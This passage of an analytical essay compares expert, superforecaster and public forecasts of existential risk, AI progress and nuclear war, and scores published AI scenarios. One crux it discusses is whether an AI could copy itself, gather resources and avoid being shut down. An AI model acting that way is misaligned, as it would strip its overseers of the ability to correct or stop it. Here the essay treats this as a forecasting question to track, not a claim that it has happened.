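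In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander argues that the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed only about things that had never happened. This is broadly right, but one of his examples supports it less well than he suggests. The experts put the chance of a severe natural plague at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%, though both had centuries of records to draw on. Alexander considers both estimates reasonable readings of the record. But this twofold difference is nearly as large as the one between their estimates for catastrophe from any cause, so the two groups still disagreed considerably despite the long record.

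The exact figures deserve little trust in any case. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger acknowledges that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement, expected the wording to matter less to experts with settled views and to superforecasters used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still exceed the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

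Waiting until 2100 would not settle who was right either. Suppose a leader begins with equal confidence in the two groups' figures for extinction by AI, and humanity survives. The leader's confidence in the superforecasters' figure should then be

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%.

Waiting 78 years would move the leading group by less than one percentage point. If humanity did not survive, no one would be left to score the forecasts. Any evidence about which group to believe therefore has to come from other questions.

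### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, the two groups disagreed about as much as before, and even the most active participants rarely changed their forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

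Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses human ability would sincerely expect little trouble by 2024 and a great deal by 2100. The mistakes about other people's views are harder to explain this way, although they could come from spending too much time with like-minded colleagues.

The debate may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread over too many questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to debate a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, though he interacted with only a small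 fraction of the participants. He said many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement unusually focused on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers or nuclear scientists at large, and some of the gap between the groups may reflect who was willing to spend months debating existential risk.

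### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the middle of a ranking and the bottom 3%.

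In the IARPA tournament, the superforecasters competed against the Good Judgment Project's other recruits. In this tournament, they competed against specialists in forecasting technical subjects over two or three years, and they were no longer more accurate than their rivals. They were still much more accurate than the public, so some of their skill evidently carried over.

Two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters of either kind. This was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is a poor reason to trust a rule's forecasts about extinction. The no-change rule, for example, gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and it would be correct every year until humanity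 died out.

Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. A leader in 2022 would have done no worse by extrapolating the trend than by consulting one superforecaster on these subjects.

The four main results on AI differ greatly from the overall tie. Three are scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to each actual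 outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For the olympiad, the experts gave 2030 as the likely year and the superforecasters gave 2035. The superforecasters also underestimated spending. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, their median for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. In 2023, Alexander cited a leaked estimate of $63 million for GPT-4.

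The superforecasters' misses on the four outcomes in the table favour the experts' view of AI progress. All four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and any one of them alone favours the experts by only two to four to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent. The evidence is strong enough to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI test scores, but it is not overwhelming.

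The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, the reverse of the AI results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two groups' overall tie therefore depends on how many questions the organisers asked about each field, and a leader who cares about AI shouldn't average the two fields.

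### What the missing correlation means

The institute then compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-term accuracy gave leaders no reason to favour the sceptics or the pessimists.

Nobody knows yet who is accurate about 2100, so this result does not prove that short-run accuracy is unrelated to long-run accuracy. The institute correlated short-run accuracy with belief, and short-run accuracy could be linked to long-run accuracy without being correlated with belief. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%. The half of the forecasters who did better on short-run questions all say 5%, while the other half divide evenly between 1% and 9%. Both halves have the same average belief, so short-run accuracy and belief are uncorrelated. Yet the better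 forecasters are exactly right about the long run, and their expected Brier score is better than the others', though only by 0.0016.

Given this result, a leader who learns that an adviser was among the most accurate participants up to 2025 learns almost nothing about whether that adviser thinks extinction is likely, and so cannot use the scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Similarly, an AI forecaster at the top of ForecastBench might well estimate extinction risk better than a weaker system, but its rank wouldn't show whether the answer should be closer to the sceptics' estimate or the pessimists'.

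The zero correlation is weak evidence even about what participants believe. Thirty-eight questions, many of them related, measure forecasting skill only roughly, and random error in that measure pulls any correlation towards zero. If, say, a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation a researcher can distinguish from chance with 169 participants.

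The participants were also too similar in accuracy, with groups differing by at most 0.18 standard deviations. It is hard to learn what skilled forecasters believe when there are hardly any unskilled ones to compare them with. Adding the public would widen the range of skill, but the public's estimates of extinction risk changed by a factor of a million depending on how the question was worded.

Perhaps the biggest problem is that the short-term questions did little to separate the competing views. The tournament's organisers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least worried about AI. Two camps that make nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores whatever happens, so better data on those questions would not show which camp is right about 2100. To learn that, the researchers needed short-term questions on which the camps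 disagreed.

### The search for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find some. It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. All had taken part in the tournament and put extinction by AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

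The participants debated at greater length this time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read each other's arguments, met in pairs on video calls, and had to summarise the opposing view, which both sides did well. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the way governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 rather than the sceptics' arguments.

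The main task was to find cruxes, which are questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

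Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀,

where *c* is the chance that the crux comes true, p₁ the estimate if it does, and p₀ the estimate if it does not. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. Karger told Rodriguez that the sceptics put METR's finding at around 1% and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. By the formula, a "no" in 2030 would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. The sceptics would change their minds a lot in a case they consider very unlikely, and hardly at all otherwise.

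Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes. The 2025 results showed that the experts had given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the test scores that AI went on to reach, but neither camp in the follow-up thought such progress had much bearing on whether AI would destroy humanity. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, or the development of lethal technologies. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

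Rosenberg and colleagues did find that both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). The groups were also fairly close on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. The thousand-year question also covered a broader list of disasters than the one about risk by 2100, so timing may not be the only reason the answers were closer. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%. This supports Karger's reading, because it shows that counting disasters short of extinction does not by itself close the gap.

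The disagreement about timing rested on a choice of reference class, much like the one the CIA's analysts faced over Cuba. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also readier to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought had a poor record in forecasting. Assuming slow change does well in tournaments, but that is no evidence about whether the arrival of something more capable than people would be an exception.

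These results come from 22 people, picked because they disagreed strongly and could argue well. Other groups might find better cruxes, and the researchers invited them to try. Still, the results undermine the hope that the two sides only needed more time to talk. Karger sees no evidence that a thousand hours would have brought agreement when 50 or 100 did not.

### What the answers in 2030 could add

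The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Topics include global temperature, the share of electricity from wind and solar power, US spending on computer research, labor force participation, and the use of nuclear weapons. The same forecasters will then have scores for forecasts made two or three years ahead and about eight years ahead. If those who did best by 2025 also do best in 2030, that would be direct evidence that forecasting skill lasts over a longer horizon. Comparing forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs cannot provide such evidence. The institute hopes to extend the comparison to questions about 2050.

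The 2030 results could also show whether the best medium-term forecasters tend to give higher or lower risks of extinction. They will share some of the first batch's problems, since forecasters who expect little change will again have an advantage on slow-moving quantities. But trends have more time to change over eight years, and forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy will have had to express that expectation in numerical forecasts.

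One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, and so would barely change the case for either group.

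Even a "yes" would mainly be evidence about how fast AI is advancing. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of what the experts had estimated without that assumption.

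## Forecasts of AI progress from 2021 to 2026

AI progress is the one field where forecasters with proven records have faced fast, unprecedented change and learned within a few years how accurate they were. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected language models to improve much more slowly than they did. Forecasters who knew about the earlier misses have since made new predictions, and most of those were also too low, which makes the errors harder to dismiss as a single surprise.

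### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, though Todd thinks only slightly. He says anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well, but "slightly" is a generous description of forecasts that could be off by a factor of three.

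Todd joined LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in August 2025 and made his formal forecasts there. The table includes two of them because he expected faster progress than most of the panel did and still greatly underestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Whose forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
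| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Most forecasters | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The revenue figures are annualised, so they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate.

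Todd compared typical forecasts with outcomes but did not calculate Brier or log scores, and some of the deadlines had not yet passed. Still, the gaps are large enough to make the direction of the error clear. They also suggest that superforecasters were no more accurate than the public on AI progress, although they were far more accurate in the 2022 tournament as a whole.

Forecasters were right about the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

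People who already believed in fast progress did better on the technical questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a test of professional hacking tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high for a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

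Even this group greatly underestimated revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

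### A 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem

Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing it by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

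Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, in September. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

The 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025 and a log score of −3.0. It was made only about half a year ahead, a range in which AI forecasters have matched professionals on ordinary questions. On this question, both the AI forecasters and the professionals were wrong. An AI forecaster's record on elections and car deliveries may therefore not carry over when a leader asks it about next year's AI.

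### Why expecting little change usually pays

Tournament forecasters usually gain points by expecting little change and discounting bold claims. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that these habits may mislead them on longer-term questions. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" may be good advice for the next few months but bad advice for the next decade. Forecasters can also pick up a useful intuition without knowing where it came from, which makes it hard to tell when to stop trusting it.

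Sempere's example is a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says zero. The pandemic takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until it does, the forecaster who says zero has the better record. Over 49 years without a pandemic, the first forecaster has a total squared error of 49 × 0.02² = 0.0196, and the second has none. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, the first adds 0.98² = 0.9604 and the second adds 1, so the first now has the lower total error, 0.98 to 1.00. A leader who checked after 20 years would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding no pandemic and ranking the wrong forecaster first.

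When a quantity grows exponentially, a little caution about its growth rate leads to a large error over time. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, shortened its estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, according to the *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the project's earlier models. The difference is hard to notice over one month, when the horizon grows by 19% instead of 13%. Over two years, it grows 64-fold at the faster rate and about 21-fold at the slower one. If the faster rate held, forecasters who kept to the slower trend would all be too low by a factor of about three.

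Todd made a version of this mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can seem out of reach for years before AI systems master most of it in a few months. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

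Discounting bold claims also led to errors, though it is generally sensible because people who run AI companies have a commercial interest in making them. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Later results support Sempere's warning, with two qualifications. First, he worried mainly about long horizons, but the Millennium forecast failed within months. The amount of change before the deadline seems to matter more than the number of years, and AI can change a great deal in half a year. Second, the habit of expecting slow change remained right for GDP and employment. Adjusting every forecast towards faster change would have improved the forecasts of test scores but worsened those of the economy, so a leader can't fix an adviser's forecasts by adjusting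 them all in the same way.

Good forecasters also vary in how strongly they have this habit. Sempere points out that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. When a leader is told what "the superforecasters" think about AI, the answer may depend on who happened to be invited.

### Bad luck on linked questions

Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a problem predicting AI progress. That view is defensible, because almost every question in Todd's comparison depends on how quickly language models improve. If the models improve faster than expected, even well-calibrated forecasters will be too low on nearly all the questions at once, and will look biased when they were only unlucky.

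The usual way to measure this is the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information about a forecaster's average error as the linked questions do. If a forecaster answers *n* questions, and the errors on any two have correlation ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If 20 questions have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent questions is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Asking more questions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

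| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 20 questions | For 100 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Luck can produce a one-sided record much more easily when forecast errors are correlated. Suppose the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so that each of the 20 outcomes has an even chance of landing above their median forecast. If the errors are independent, 15 or more outcomes will land above it only 2% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance of 15 or more is 6 in 21, or 29%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts.

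The Millennium Problems are linked in the same way. If two were solved in one year, the same advance in AI would probably lie behind both, so the second solution would add little evidence against the 5% forecast. An event correctly given a 5% chance will also happen one time in 20.

Forecasts made in 2022, in 2025 and in summer 2026 were mostly too low, and bad luck is a less plausible explanation when the same error recurs. If each round had an even chance of erring in either direction, all three would be too low one time in eight, which alone is modest evidence against bad luck. But the people forecasting in 2026 had seen the earlier rounds err in the same direction, and good forecasters are supposed to learn from that. Todd did learn from it, which shows that it was possible.

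The enthusiasts in the Epoch AI survey may have succeeded because they understood something that others missed, or simply because they leaned towards fast progress in a year when progress was fast. People who write about these forecasts tend to pick the ones that failed badly, which makes the record look worse than it is. A habit shared by forecasters seems a likelier explanation for the errors than luck, but there have been too few separate surprises to be sure.

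### What Kokotajlo foresaw in 2021

Some people did expect AI to advance this fast, and a leader might reasonably ask them for advice instead. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as a plausible continuation of the year before.

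*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that successful AI forecasters earned their reputation on technical questions, mostly by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts even when the resulting predictions sounded like science fiction. The future of AI now depends more on politics, geopolitics, economics and culture. These forecasters have a worse record in those areas, and Nardo thinks the same methods fail or mislead there.

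The essay "What 2026 Looks Like" can't have a Brier score because it tells a story instead of giving probabilities. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) instead grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. By the reviewer's yearly counts, 19 were completely right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were completely right, but only seven of the 16 for 2024 were. This is an impressive record for a story, and the reviewer thought even the wrong predictions had been hard to make.

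The reviewer had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, but gives no separate figures. The table therefore goes through the main claims, using the reviewer's notes, Nardo's list and an interview in which Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

| Prediction in *What 2026 Looks Like* | Subject | What happened |
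|---|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents | Technical | Right, with roughly the right dates |
| The largest training run in 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Technical | About right |
| Developers create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Technical | Wrong; they used tasks in mathematics, coding and web research |
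| By 2023 AI earns enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Commercial | Right |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industrial | Wrong |
| The United States and China fight over chip exports in 2024 | Political | Right, but two years late |
| AI propaganda surges | Political | Much less than he expected |
| Ideological groups split off into separate internets | Political | Wrong |
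| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Political | Probably wrong, in his own view |

The table mostly fits Nardo's argument. The chip dispute is an important exception because it concerned a government decision that few people were discussing in 2021. Kokotajlo also missed some technical details. He told Collier that he had worked out the obvious next steps with existing technology and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

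Grading a forecast written as a story is less reliable than scoring a probability. The reviewer lists Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among his most impressive, but Collier counts it as a miss. The prediction had no number attached, so both readings are possible.

Forecasts in this record are linked too. The three political misses at the bottom of the table all follow from one idea, that governments, parties and companies would quickly use AI to steer opinion. The technical successes at the top follow largely from another, that language models would keep improving as developers scaled them up. Kokotajlo may therefore have been right about one big idea and wrong about another, which is much less evidence about his general skill in either field than the same number of independent forecasts would provide.

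### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) provides a second test, with a larger team and more preparation. It presents a scenario of AI progress up to the arrival of superhuman systems, month by month in places. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were later because they gave considerable weight to much longer delays.

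The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures has been about 65% as fast as the group's AI 2027 scenario predicted. By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, events that take a year in the scenario would take 16 months. The scenario was therefore too fast overall, but Todd still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

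The figure depends a lot on which version of the forecast is used. Progress on the time horizon for coding was 1.04 times as fast as predicted when compared with a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast when compared with their originally published graph, which contained an error.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents begin to work more like employees in 2025 | Technical | Broadly right |
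| The best score on SWE-bench, a software test, is 85% by mid-2025 | Technical | 74.5% |
| Training AI to write code also makes it a skilled hacker | Technical | Right, and powerful hacking came about a year early |
| The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | Commercial | About $65 billion |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Commercial | 0–2 months at the end of 2025 |
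| The Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading company in early 2026 | Political | Similar, but earlier; Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 |
| The government's growing role pushes out "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027 | Political | Loosely similar; the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 |
| China centralises its AI companies and computing by mid-2026 | Political | Wrong; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete |
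| AI becomes a much bigger public concern | Political | No rise in the survey the authors had chosen |

The political predictions have a more mixed record than Nardo's argument implies. FutureSearch thought the scenario far-fetched in 2025 but a year later found its parallels with the Pentagon's behaviour unnerving. Some of these parallels require a generous reading. For example, individuals in the scenario lose their positions inside an AI company, whereas in reality a whole company fell out with the government over limits on how its AI could be used. FutureSearch admits that it is hard to measure how many of a story's details came true, or how closely.

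*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, reports the opposite pattern to Nardo's. As of spring 2026, it listed 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Its author writes that most predictions about capabilities were running late, while those about safety, security and governance were arriving early. If that is right, the scenario's predictions about risks and politics were better than its predictions about test scores.

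But the tracker's main example of an early risk is an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself. That is a technical ability, although the tracker lists it under security. Without this example, the evidence of political foresight is mostly the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies, which are again closer to one success than to several.

Two clear misses count against that, both on questions that matter a great deal to a leader. The authors wrote in August that China's awakening to AI, as their scenario describes it, "has not yet happened". They call their forecast of public concern their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems to get much more attention than it did a year ago. The enthusiasts in the Epoch AI survey also overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who follow AI closely overestimate how closely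 others follow it. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did.

A third forecast shows the same pattern. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that freely downloadable models would fade away, bears on the essay's argument about competition between countries. Developers choose whether to release such models, so no one could have settled the question from a chart of computing power.

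### Skill with trends and skill with governments

Nardo is probably right that the two skills differ, though there are too few hits and misses to prove it. The better argument is that computing power, test scores and time horizons have years of fairly regular data behind them, while a government's decision may depend on a single leader, an election or a scandal, with no trend to extrapolate. The technical trends are also steadier because many people working independently push them in the same direction, so one company's delay hardly changes them. Nardo lists questions that now matter for AI, such as how the public will respond to a serious warning incident and whether job losses will set off a populist backlash. Correctly forecasting FrontierMath scores doesn't show any special ability to answer these questions.

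When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the essay but more technological change, including AI that greatly speeds up its own development. Each extra step makes the full scenario less likely.

These forecasters also change their views quickly. According to the tracker, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarterly update. FutureSearch, which had been more sceptical from the start, moved its forecast for a similar milestone from 2032 to 2031. Good forecasters revise their forecasts on new evidence, but a leader planning around such a date should expect it to shift again before the plan is finished.

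A leader could ask people who extrapolate trends well to forecast AI capabilities, and people with strong records on ordinary politics to forecast the political response. That seems better than asking either group to forecast both. But the political forecasters would still be judging how governments behave in a situation that no government has faced, and they would still tend to expect little change.

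Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's timelines have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The group considers this more informative than estimating how likely various slowdowns are. The forecasts therefore leave out the kind of intervention that a head of government would be considering when deciding whether to halt training for a year.

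## The probability of nuclear war

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress found out within a few years, but forecasts of nuclear war get almost no such feedback. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the lowest forecasts have always scored best, whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky. A leader deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs to know whether its chance is 1% or 0.1%, and a forecasting record provides very little evidence about which is right.

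### Estimates for 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts had at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Participants completed two surveys between March and August 2024, and the median participant spent nine hours on them. A separate group of 401 members of the public took a shorter version.

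| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Yearly chance implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.50% |

The medians of the two professional groups differ by a factor of five, but people within each group disagreed much more. Even the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates spans a factor of 15, so a leader who consulted only one superforecaster could easily hear a figure far from the median.

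Participants who gave high estimates cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low estimates stressed that deterrence has worked since 1945 and that most leaders want to avoid disaster. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities. The sample included very few people from East Asia or Eastern Europe, which is a serious gap in a survey about Russia, China and the Koreas.

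The 2022 existential risk tournament gives another reason for caution. The median superforecaster there put a 1.8% chance on nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The median in the 2024 survey was lower, even though the threshold there was only 10 million deaths. The 2022 forecast covered five more years, but its implied yearly chance was also higher. The groups had different members, which may explain the disagreement, but the two medians cannot both be accurate.

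The tournament's organisers describe a likely source of such inconsistencies in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but overestimate it when someone asks them to think about it.

### The forecasts from 1997

Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 34 people who forecast proliferation and border changes in 1997 how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, against a military or civilian target, within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table shows the average forecasts and the constant yearly chance that would produce each one.

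| Deadline | Proliferation specialists | Yearly chance | Others | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 2047 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 2097 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

No one used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists have the better record so far. Their average Brier score on the 25-year forecast was 0.02, better than the others' 0.07. But this is a single question with a single outcome, and a forecast of zero would have scored better than either group's average. If a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the specialists would have done worse, averaging 0.85 on the two resolved forecasts against 0.73 for the others.

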